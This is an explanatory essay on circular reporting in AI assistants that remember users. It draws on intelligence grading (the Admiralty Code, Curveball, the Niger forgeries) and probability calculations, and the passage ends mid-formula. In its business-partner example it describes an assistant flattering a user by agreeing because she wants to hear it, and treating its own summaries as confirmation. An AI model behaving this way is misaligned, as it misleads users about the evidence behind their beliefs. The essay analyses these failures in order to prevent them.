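# Preventing circular reporting in assistants that remember their users

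## Circular reporting and how assistants remember

Circular reporting happens when someone receives the same piece of information by several routes and mistakes it for independent confirmation. It occurs in intelligence work, journalism and scholarship, mostly through carelessness, though people can also plant a claim in several places to make others believe it. In 2008 a student made up the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, an American relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Several British newspapers, a book from the University of Chicago and a scholarly work from Cambridge repeated it. Anyone who then looked the nickname up would have found half a dozen respectable publications using it, all of which had got it from the student's edit, directly or indirectly.

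AI assistants can make the same mistake, because many now keep information about their users between conversations. Something a user mentions in March can come back in June as a saved note, a line in a summary and a passage from the old chat. These look like separate items, but they may all come from one remark.

### Reports, sources and evidence roots

Suppose Anna walks past a bakery at noon, sees the lights off and concludes that it has gone out of business. She tells Ben and Carla. Ben tells David on Monday. Carla tells him on Tuesday, forgets that she did, and tells him again on Thursday. By the weekend David is quite sure that the bakery has gone out of business.

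How much David has learned depends on whether he counts reports, sources or evidence roots. A *report* is any single statement of a claim, whether a remark, a summary, a stored memory or a document, and David has heard three. A *source* is the person, document or system from which a report comes, and he has two, Ben and Carla. An *evidence root* is a distinct original observation from which one or more reports descend, and he has only one, Anna's glance at a dark window. His confidence should depend mostly on the number of roots, but unlike the other two counts, he can't get that number from what people told him. He would have to ask Ben and Carla how they know. Their answers would give him the *lineage* of each report, the record of which evidence roots and earlier reports it descends from.

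One source can also pass on more than one root. If Ben had gone to the bakery himself, found the shelves empty, and then telephoned the landlord, he would be passing on two. A rule that counted people would give his report too little weight.

Even reports with separate roots may provide less evidence than they seem to. Reports are *independent* when their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. Ben's and Carla's reports about the bakery are not independent. If the bakery is in fact still open and Ben is wrong, Carla is more likely to be wrong too, because both rely on Anna. Two thermometers on one faulty power supply are not independent either, although each takes its own reading.

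In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warns that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini, Google's assistant, to assume that the user loves golf, when in fact the user loves a son who plays it. Each photo is a separate observation, so together they are strong evidence of where the user spends the weekend. But they are weak evidence that the user loves golf, because the son explains every one of them. Whether records count as independent evidence therefore depends on the claim they are used to support.

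### From a conversation to a memory and back

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works from what training has fixed in it and from the text in its prompt. *Persistent memory* is information about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next, and developers provide it by adding a store outside the model, along with software that writes to the store and reads from it. Designs differ a good deal, but the usual path runs roughly like this:

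1. The user and the assistant hold a conversation.
2. The system extracts statements that look worth keeping. From an hour of talk about a late delivery it might keep only that the user runs a small firm with a partner.
3. It consolidates them. *Consolidation* is the step in which a memory system rewrites conversation into short stored statements, often merging new material with old. A tentative remark does not always come out of this step tentative.
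4. It stores the result, sometimes with a pointer back to the conversation and sometimes without one.
5. When the user later writes something new, the system retrieves the stored items that seem relevant and places them in the prompt, where the model reads them along with the new message.

The last step involves heavy selection. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini 3 could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which the system picks out and synthesises the pieces that seem to fit the request. The model answers from this digest, and the number of observations behind each line is easily lost.

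This path also loops, because the assistant's reply becomes part of the new conversation, which takes the process back to the first step. If the reply repeats a stored claim, and the system extracts statements from replies as well as from the user's messages, the claim can go through the process again without anyone having observed anything new. Something similar happened to Alex Haley, the author of *Roots*. He took his family's story of an ancestor named Kunta Kinte to the Gambia and told it to a group of local experts. He later met a man there who told him a strikingly similar story, and he took this as confirmation, although the man was retelling Haley's own account.

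Retrieving a stored claim puts it in the prompt, where it can influence the answer whether or not it deserves to. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that merely influence it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. For a stored claim, support has to come from an observation at the start of its lineage.

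### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini form memories

The companies outline their memory features in announcements and help pages but leave out most of the technical detail. These outlines are enough to show where copies and guesses can enter.

The earliest of these features, ChatGPT's saved memories, was close to note-taking. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature launched in April 2024, and ChatGPT wrote memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported a major upgrade of that process on 4 June 2026.

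Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction with Claude. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the older version of the feature, which summarises a user's conversations into one synthesis and updates it every 24 hours. The newer version saves individual topics during the chat, either on Claude's own initiative or at the user's request, and these topics include the people in the user's work and life. Gemini also learns from past conversations, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* states that the setting is on by default. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. Unlike a summary, which is meant to repeat what the user told the assistant, an insight is a conclusion about the user that the assistant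 drew itself. Once saved, it becomes a *stored inference*.

OpenAI's own showcase for dreaming contains a stored inference. Once the date has passed, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is usually right, and better than recommending Singapore takeaways to someone in California. But the system can record the trip as having happened only because the date has passed, even if the user never said they went. Google admits to errors of this type. Venkatachary writes that the model often treats a record of a transaction as a completed action, and so misses that the user cancelled the reservation or returned the book.

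OpenAI evaluates memory on whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. These criteria are sensible for details such as a user's camera equipment or preference for vegetarian dinners, where the user is the authority and a single mention is enough. None of these criteria measures whether the assistant's confidence in a contested claim matches the evidence for it.

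Ordinary use can leave copies of the same fact in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of personal context. Saved memories are stored separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat may leave the memory in place, and a user who wants to remove a fact has to check everywhere it might appear. Claude's newer memory entries also remain after the original conversations are deleted, whereas the older daily synthesis dropped material from deleted chats. Google tells Gemini users that to remove a fact that came from a connected app, they must both delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because either source can bring it back. The companies give this advice for privacy, but it also matters for circular reporting, because one remark sits in two or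 three places and a later search may fetch all of them.

Users can also import memories from a competing assistant. Gemini provides a prompt that asks the other assistant to summarise what it knows about the user, who then pastes the summary into Gemini to be saved. Google also lets users upload their full chat history from the other service. Someone who does both gives Gemini the same remark twice, once as the user typed it and once as another company's system condensed it. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) examines Google's published mock-up of a pasted "memory log" and argues that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". That is probably too strong for a user's home town or a sister's name, but it seems about right for anything that involved judgement, such as what the user thinks of a colleague.

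Users can check some of what an assistant remembers. Gemini's new Memory summary sorts remembered details into categories such as work and relationships, and lets users edit them and see a history of changes. Keverenge (2026) tried it in November and describes it in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*. Claude lists its saved topics and links back to the original chats when it refers to them. ChatGPT can display the sources behind a personalised reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor and that the memory summary leaves things out. Corrections do not always hold. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse.

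All of these controls depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. That works well enough for a memory about steak but badly for a suspicion, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will think the stored version of it is accurate.

### Seven reports and a bank statement

Suppose a user tells her assistant in five separate chats that her business partner is hiding money. All five remarks are based on one observation, a balance that was lower than she expected. Over the same weeks, the assistant writes two summaries for its memory, and both repeat the claim. Later she uploads a bank statement that suggests otherwise. The statement is a new observation that she did not produce, though it doesn't settle the matter, since a dishonest partner might be using another account.

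The assistant now has seven reports that the partner is hiding money. Five come from the user and two from the assistant itself, which has observed nothing. All seven trace back to one evidence root. The single opposing report comes from a different source and has its own root. All eight items could in principle reach the same prompt, because OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories and uploaded files among the things ChatGPT may draw on.

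Two things can go wrong when she next asks about her partner. First, the assistant may end up with the wrong degree of belief, meaning the probability that its answers imply when nobody is pressing it for a particular one. It treats seven reports as seven confirmations, weighs them against one bank statement and concludes that the partner is almost certainly a thief. It would make the same error answering from the same records if the question came from an accountant with no stake in the quarrel.

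Or the assistant may weigh the records correctly, including the bank statement, but still tell her that she is right because she wants to hear it. This second failure is deference, and it does not depend on what the assistant would have told the accountant. Both failures can produce *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence warrants, and they may look identical in a single reply. But they need different remedies. Keeping better track of evidence could fix the first failure without reducing deference. Training an assistant to contradict people more readily might reduce deference but leave the assistant just as overconfident when the accountant asks. The two failures can also make each other worse, since an agreeable reply that the system saves becomes an eighth report.

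An assistant could easily overcorrect by ignoring everything the user says after her first remark. She may be right about her partner, and in a sixth chat she may mention an invoice for the first time. The assistant would then discard this new information along with the repetitions. It needs a way to tell a new observation from a repeated one, using stored text that often looks the same in either case.

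Human analysts faced this problem long before assistants existed, and intelligence services devised grading schemes to deal with it. The best known, the Admiralty Code, grades the source's record and the item of information separately. Can such a scheme, designed for professional analysts, stop an assistant from counting those seven reports as seven confirmations?

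## How intelligence services grade sources and trace reports

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO and the US Army later adopted it. Officers use it to grade raw intelligence, such as an informant's story or an intercepted message, which tends to arrive incomplete and unverified. The grading officer gives each report a letter and a number, such as B2. This grade goes with the report to an analyst, who often took no part in the grading and may learn little else about the report's origin.

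### Letters and numbers

The letter is the *source reliability grade*, which rates the source's record. The number is the *information credibility grade*, which rates one item of information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the wording that the US Army and NATO used at the time:

| Letter | Source | Number | Item of information |
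|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An F for a source or a 6 for information means that the grader can't tell how good it is, so neither is really the lowest grade. Under NATO's 2003 standard, quoted in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), F is for a source that nobody has used before, while E is for one that "has proved unworthy of any confidence". Similarly, 6 is for information so new that there is nothing to compare it with, while 5 is for information that contradicts what earlier reports have established.

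The grader has to judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) separately, because a source's track record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. Suppose an informant who has been right for ten years reports that a general is about to defect, while everything else suggests that the general is loyal. The informant should still get an A, and the report a 5. A compromise grade of C3 would make this look like an unremarkable report from a middling source, when either a trusted informant is wrong or everyone else has missed something.

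Samet explains the letter as an estimate of how often a source's reports are true. The number, which the Army called "accuracy", is the probability that the reported fact is true given all the other available information. That information includes earlier reports, so repetition can affect the grade mainly through the number.

The 2003 standard allows the top number, 1, only if the grader can state with certainty that the information "originates from another source than the already existing information" on the subject. Fifty reports from one informant therefore can't receive a 1, however well they agree.

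The condition for a 2 is looser. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services handle testimony, a report can get a 2 even if nobody can guarantee that its source is independent, provided that the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely enough to be true. The number of reports can therefore help to justify a 2 but is not enough for a 1. The difference between the grades is small in practice. When Samet asked 37 US Army captains to interpret them, they put the chance that a report was true at 93 per cent for a 1 and 79 per cent for a 2. If seven reports that a business partner is hiding money all came from one glance at a bank balance, they would not qualify for a 1 but might still be graded 2, "probably true".

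### What a 1 does not record

Suppose David applies the code to the news about the bakery. Ben is usually right about local matters, so he gets a B. Carla has told David the same thing, so David writes B1. This is a mistake, because Ben and Carla both heard it from Anna. If Carla had instead seen a closing-down notice on the bakery door herself, B1 would have been correct. Someone who later reads the grade cannot tell from it whether Carla's report was independent of Ben's.

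The grade doesn't record whether or how David checked that Carla's report was independent, or even that hers was the confirming report. If she later admits that she was repeating Anna, nobody can tell from the grade that the 1 should be removed.

The word "source" causes part of the trouble, because it can mean either the person who delivers a report or the place where the information began. *From Unreliable Sources* recounts a related criticism from 2019, when Irwin and Mandel, two researchers who study intelligence analysis, faulted the NATO standard for failing to separate a first-hand source from one who passes on what others said. Kelly and colleagues used a newer version of the scale that labels a 1 "completely credible" without mentioning other sources, which may make it easier to forget that the rating depends on them.

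Repetition can also inflate the letter. If David raises his opinion of Ben as a source because Carla agrees with him, then Anna's one glance has improved Ben's record as well as the report's number. *From Unreliable Sources* rejects this way of grading people because agreement with other testimony doesn't change how reliable a source is. An adversary can exploit such grading by planting several sources who back each other up. The paper's objection is a little too strong as a general rule, because agreement with someone who looked for themselves is some evidence that Ben is careful, although agreement that comes from a shared origin is not.

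The same critique describes a second way to corrupt the letter grade. An adversary can feed analysts many accurate but trivial reports through one source until the source earns a good grade, then use it to pass on a single damaging lie. The source's overall rate of true reports stays high, but its rate on reports as important as the lie matters more, and the lie may be the only such report.

### Citations, descriptions and recalls

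Other practices do more to trace where a report began. In the United States, the main rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, covers the finished assessments that analysts send to readers. The current version replaced one from October 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the older text, which required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all the significant reporting behind an assessment's judgements, including its levels of confidence. The stated aim was to let readers understand both the quantity and the quality of the underlying information, which need to be kept separate to guard against circular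 reporting.

A citation identifies a report but gives little idea of how good it is. ODNI's *ICD 203*, which sets standards for analysis, therefore requires analysts to add source descriptors, short notes on whatever affects a source's quality and credibility. A descriptor can cover what a letter grade can't, such as whether the informant attended the meeting or only heard about it, and what the informant stands to gain. ODNI's *ICD 208 Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also asks for sourcing that lets readers find and retrieve the sources, though without exhaustive lists.

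Citations and source descriptors let an analyst trace an assessment back to its reports, which shows more of its lineage than a grade such as B1 does. The trace still may not reach the evidence roots. Two cited reports can come from the same informant, and an agency that protects him by describing him vaguely, in different words each time, can make him look like two people. Someone has to compare the reports and ask how each source got the information.

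*From Unreliable Sources* suggests that the analyst draw the routes by which the information could have travelled and look for places where they could have crossed. Phone records may show that two sources were in the same place before they told the same story. Sources who are hostile to each other are less likely to have shared information. Differences in vocabulary, technical knowledge and detail suggest separate routes. So do some contradictions, unless somebody added them to make the stories look independent.

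Two reports can confirm each other even if one led to the other, as long as no content passed between their sources. The same work gives the example of witnesses who have sworn one another to secrecy. An investigator persuades one to talk, then tells the others that somebody has talked, but not what was said. The others then give their own accounts. The first testimony caused the rest, but the witnesses didn't learn what to say from each other.

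An informant who claims to speak for a whole network is a particularly awkward case. In Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, a vacuum-cleaner salesman working for British intelligence invents his agents and collects their pay. London receives reports that seem to come from several people but all come from him. *From Unreliable Sources* calls this a bottleneck and advises analysts to seek proof that the network exists before they treat its members as separate sources.

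Tracing also has to work forwards, from a bad source to its reports and the assessments that relied on them. When an agency concludes that an informant is fabricating information, it can send the other agencies a *burn notice*, a formal warning that the informant is a fabricator or otherwise unreliable. The agency should then recall the informant's reports, either withdrawing them or reissuing them with a warning. After that, each recipient has to find and reconsider the assessments that used those reports. Most of this work remains if the notice names only the informant, because an analyst may hold one of the informant's reports without knowing who supplied it.

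### One informant, a hundred reports

In 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on mobile laboratories where Iraq made biological weapons. The BND passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the codename Curveball and circulated almost a hundred reports based on his accounts between early 2000 and the autumn of 2001. The CIA could not question him directly until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

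The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, reported in 2005 that the official US estimate of October 2002 had relied very largely on Curveball for its claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He described an eyewitness and cited three other sources who he said had corroborated the man's account.

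One of the three was an Iraqi major who had defected. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a burn notice, correctly warning that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall the report that came from him. Analysts went on citing the report, and nine months later his account was presented to the Security Council as confirmation of Curveball's story.

Curveball's story also persuaded people because it was so elaborate. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that this had the logic backwards. When two people who have not been in contact give the same elaborate story, the detail is impressive, because they would hardly have invented it twice. When only one person tells it, each added detail is one more thing that could be false, and a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories is less probable to begin with than a claim that it had some weapons somewhere. (The same work describes the laboratories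 as chemical, but Curveball's claims were about biological agents.)

The WMD Commission found that analysts' confidence about Iraq's biological weapons had fed their confidence about its chemical ones. If Iraq was hiding one programme, it was presumably hiding the other, and this made ambiguous evidence about chemical plants seem more suspicious. Analysts did not have to repeat anything Curveball had said for this to happen, because they were using a judgement based on his story as evidence on a question the story did not cover. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report used the term "layering" for building assessments on earlier judgements without carrying the uncertainty forward.

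Layering would be hard to catch by counting sources, since an official estimate is a respectable document to cite. The analyst would need to know what evidence the estimate rested on. Using the biological judgement was not unreasonable, because a government that has one secret weapons programme is more likely to have another. The error was to treat the biological programme as settled when most of the case for it came from one man whom the CIA had not met.

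In 2004 the US agencies recalled Curveball's reports. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

Much of the other testimony about Iraqi weapons came from exiles who wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that if the agencies had traced these accounts, they would probably have found that they led back to the same political organisations in the West instead of to events in Iraq. It also describes how, before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite Christian sources assured Israeli intelligence that Lebanese people would welcome the invaders as liberators. People with the same motive can give the same false account without ever speaking to each other. An analyst who checked only for contact between them would find none and might treat them as independent, even though their errors were related.

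### One set of forgeries, several services

Between October 2001 and March 2002, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents that appeared to record the deal. The United States passed copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003, and on 7 March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

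By then the story seemed to have support from several governments. According to the Senate committee, France had also told the United States that it had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. US officials did not learn until March 2003 that the French had relied on the same forged documents. The CIA eventually concluded that the earlier Italian reports had come from the forgeries too. An official in Washington who had counted countries would have found two allied services in agreement and a set of documents supporting them.

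Britain's part is disputed. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi efforts to obtain uranium in Africa. The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry, held that this claim was well founded because British intelligence had come from several other sources and Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The British government never published that intelligence, so outsiders can't check whether it was independent of the forgeries.

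The CIA tried to get new evidence. In February 2002 it sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger, and he concluded that a sale was unlikely. He also brought back a former prime minister's remark that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected that it wanted uranium. The Senate committee found that most analysts thought Wilson's report mildly supported the original story, while State Department analysts thought it supported their own doubts. Analysts interpreted the new evidence in light of earlier reports that turned out to come from a forger.

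Counting sources instead of reports would have helped a good deal with Curveball, because almost a hundred reports came from one informant and a few weak sources. It would not have been enough in the Niger affair, because the Italian and French services were separate sources with separate staffs but relied on the same set of papers. To discover that, someone had to ask each service what its information was based on. Services are often reluctant to answer, because the answer can expose the people who supply their information.

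### How people assign and read the grades

The code works only if officers assign the letter and the number separately and readers understand what the pair means. Researchers have tested both conditions since the 1960s, with poor results for separate assignment.

In a study published in 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades that officers gave to reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports carried grades. In 87 per cent of the grades given, the letter and the number held the same place on their scales, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Irwin and Mandel later called B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it marks the information as valuable without sounding overconfident or careless.

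In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which their instructors had a model answer. The officers' letter grades differed from the instructors' about one time in seven, but their number grades differed about half the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not improve their grading.

Some of the clustering makes sense. Samet points out that when an officer has no other evidence, the best estimate of whether a report is true is how often its source has been right. The officer will naturally grade a lone report from a B source as a 2. But the analyst who receives "B2" doesn't know that the 2 came from the B. If the analyst becomes more confident because of the letter, and then again because of the number, they count the source's good record twice. This is a small case of circular reporting within the grading code, and the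 rule that officers should judge the two separately exists partly to prevent it.

In Samet's own experiment on how people read the grades, 37 captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence did the same set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they knew that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps, and they had to use a report for each camp to decide which was in more danger. When one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1, the captains followed the better number in 72 per cent of choices in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

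They also gave a probability to each of the 25 pairs from A1 to E5. An A1 got 96 per cent on average. An E1, which comes from an unreliable source but has confirmation from others, got about 75 per cent, while an A5 got less than 40. A drop of one number lowered the probability as much as a drop of roughly two letters. This is a sensible way to read the scales if the numbers are right, but it means that an officer who mistakes repetition for confirmation can lead most readers to believe an unreliable informant's claim.

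When the captains had to guess a missing number from a letter, only 10 of the 37 treated the two as independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2 and so on. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the pairs. The average rank correlation between any two of them was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they disagreed about the probability each grade expressed, with answers ranging from 40 to 80 per cent for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". Each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, but the scales may be less reliable than this suggests, because Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, as their patterns of answers were incoherent. Kelly and colleagues, describing work that Samet published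 in the same year, report that in a third of cases an officer's choice between two camps was inconsistent with the probabilities that officer had given, or the probabilities were tied.

Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each participant saw six pairs of grades, with no report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. A better letter and a better number both raised the ratings, in most comparisons by about the same amount. The letter had a larger effect only on ratings of trustworthiness. The analysts rated an E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, but there was no such difference for less extreme pairs, so Samet's finding that the number dominates was not clearly replicated. Samet's captains had been thinking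 about attacks on camps, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that a realistic report may lead people to weigh the number more.

Kelly and colleagues also tested a 2023 finding by Mandel and others that people rated conflicting pairs, such as A5, less consistently than matching ones, such as A1. That would be a problem for the code, which has two scales so that it can express conflicting pairs. When Kelly and colleagues scored consistency differently, the analysts were least consistent on the matching pairs. But the old scoring method favoured extreme answers, which matching pairs tend to attract, and the new one mildly penalises them. Neither result settles the question, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

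Analysts and members of the public responded in much the same way, although 62 per cent of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13 per cent of the public. So either the scales are fairly easy to pick up or training in them adds little.

Samet's experiment and that of Kelly and colleagues both gave participants grades that had already been assigned, so neither tested whether an officer can recognise that two reports come from the same original source before assigning a 1. Samet briefly asked what a 1 is worth when a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable thing, but did not design the experiment to answer that question.

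### Keeping the code or replacing it

Samet wanted to replace the pair of ratings with a single figure, the probability that the report is true. The officer would estimate it from everything available, including the source's record, which the service would still keep separately. Readers agree much more closely on what "70 per cent" means than on what "possibly true" means, and 21 of the 37 captains liked the idea of a single scale. *From Unreliable Sources* makes a similar complaint based on probability theory. The code gives the analyst two of the inputs to a judgement, how plausible the claim was beforehand and how well the source passes on what happened, but no method for combining them.

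However, a single figure would probably make circular reporting harder to detect. An analyst who receives "93 per cent" can't tell whether it came from one excellent source, from two people who looked for themselves, or from one rumour that arrived by two routes. An officer who assigns a 1 at least makes a claim about other sources that someone can challenge.

The two grades are also quick to write, and officers agree well enough on their order to use them for deciding what to read first. A pair such as A5 can mark a report that seems improbable but comes from a reliable source. Before Egypt attacked in 1973, Israeli intelligence dismissed human sources' warnings of the plan because an attack seemed so unlikely. A single low probability would have made those warnings look like any other weak report. The code also lets an officer admit ignorance with an F or a 6, though Samet regarded these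 as an easy way out of difficult cases.

Services can supplement the code with more information about the source and the report. Irwin and Mandel proposed a list of questions for analysts to ask routinely, which *From Unreliable Sources* reproduces. Some concern the source's competence and motives, including what the source believes the service wants to hear. Others concern whether the source saw the event or is relaying someone else's account, and how the information may have changed on its way up the reporting chain. An officer who wrote the answers beside a B1 would supply most of what the grade leaves out, but every report would take more work.

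Tracing will often show that reports are only partly independent. Two informants may have watched the same convoy from different hills, then discussed it over dinner before either reported it. The second report still adds some evidence, but less than if they hadn't talked, and the grading code has no letter or number for how much less.

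## How much a repeated report is worth

You can use probability theory to calculate how much a repeated report is worth if you know, or are willing to assume, how the reports depend on each other. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief.

The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. To update on a piece of evidence, one multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

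### One accusation counted seven times

Suppose that before the user says she suspects her business partner of hiding money, the assistant gives that claim a probability of 0.10. Suppose also that a user in her position is three times as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, as is the one for the bank statement below. Nobody has measured how often such accusations are right. Her first remark multiplies the odds by 3, from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 0.25. The assistant should now take the suspicion seriously but still think it is probably wrong.

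If the assistant treats her five remarks as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times, raising them to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If it also counts its own two summaries, the odds reach 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996.

Then she uploads the bank statement. Suppose such a statement is a fifth as likely if the partner is hiding money as if the partner is honest, so its likelihood ratio is 0.2.

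| What the assistant counts | Belief before the statement | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| One accusation | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Five remarks | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Five remarks and two summaries | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The bank statement divides the odds by five in every row. An assistant that counted the accusation once now has little reason to suspect the partner, while one that counted it seven times has barely changed its belief. The second assistant would need four independent statements of this strength to bring its belief below one half. The two summaries alone multiply the odds by nine, which more than cancels the bank statement's effect.

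Double counting therefore makes a belief hard to correct as well as too strong. The assistant has given the bank statement the right weight, but it would seem to be ignoring the statement because it double-counted the earlier report weeks before. A developer might then try to fix the wrong problem by making the assistant give more weight to contrary evidence.

### When repetition adds something

When a user repeats a remark, the assistant should multiply the odds by the remark's likelihood ratio given everything it has already heard. Suppose a user is worried about her partner and is just as likely to keep bringing the subject up whether or not her worry is correct. Each repetition then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

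The ratio need not be exactly 1. If the partner is honest, the user might have found an innocent explanation by now and dropped the subject, so her continuing to raise it is slight evidence against the partner. If each of her four later remarks is 1.1 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, together they raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.33, which is still far below 0.96.

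If a user tells the assistant her weight every morning, thirty messages may look almost identical, but each contains a new reading. An assistant that kept only the first would lose most of the evidence and miss any change in her weight.

Even so, her thirty readings are not independent reports of her weight. If her scales always read two kilograms too high, averaging the readings reduces the daily fluctuations but not this error. The error does cancel out when she compares readings to see whether she has lost weight, so they are better evidence of a change than of her actual weight.

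### Reports that partly overlap

The readings from the scales fall somewhere between copies and independent reports. A standard formula gives the number of independent reports that would be worth as much as *k* overlapping ones:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from comparing the average of independent reports with the average of correlated ones. If each report's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent reports has error variance *v/n*, and the average of *k* correlated reports has error variance *v*[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/*k*. Setting these variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number.

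Suppose half the error variance in the weight readings comes from the scales and half from daily fluctuation, so that ρ is 0.5. Seven readings are then worth 1.75 independent ones and thirty are worth 1.94. No number of readings from these scales can be worth more than 2, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, all reports are equally accurate, and every pair has the same correlation. These assumptions are plausible enough for bathroom scales but don't fit an accusation, which is either true or false.

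Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a yes-or-no case. In their model, a source holds a view that may be wrong and sends out three reports of it, each of which may garble that view. Each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers keep this figure fixed and vary the dependence, which is the correlation between any two reports being right. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and all the errors come from garbling. At 1, the three reports are exact copies of the source's view, which may be wrong.

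| Dependence | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth under the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds as much as 0.527 of an independent report, and the third adds only 0.176. The value falls so quickly because two agreeing reports already leave little doubt about what the source thinks. A third reduces that doubt further but doesn't show whether the source is right. In the same model, even a hundred agreeing reports at this dependence are worth less than 1.8 independent ones. The Gaussian formula is a fair approximation for three yes-or-no reports but a poor one for a hundred, for which it gives almost 3.3.

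A simpler remedy is a *count-once rule*, which lets each source or evidence root add to confidence only once. This is correct when the reports are copies, but too strict when they are less dependent. Shao and colleagues calculated how much such rules misstate the correct probability when two sources send three reports each. At a dependence of 0.3, counting every report gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points, while counting only each source's earliest report gives about 15. At 0.6, counting every report has the larger error, about 14 points compared with 11.

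If the rule instead takes the majority view among a source's three reports and counts that once, the typical error drops to about 7 points at a dependence of 0.3 and 3 points at 0.6. These are errors in the rules themselves, before any language model tries to follow them.

The five remarks about the partner are almost fully dependent on one another, because they all go back to one low balance. A count-once rule would handle them well, but it would handle the daily weights badly if it treated the user as a single source and kept only one of her messages.

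### Why retelling cannot create evidence

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a more general definition that doesn't depend on normal errors or yes-or-no claims. Let Θ (theta) be the unknown truth, R the reports already received and Z a new report. The new report adds nothing when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

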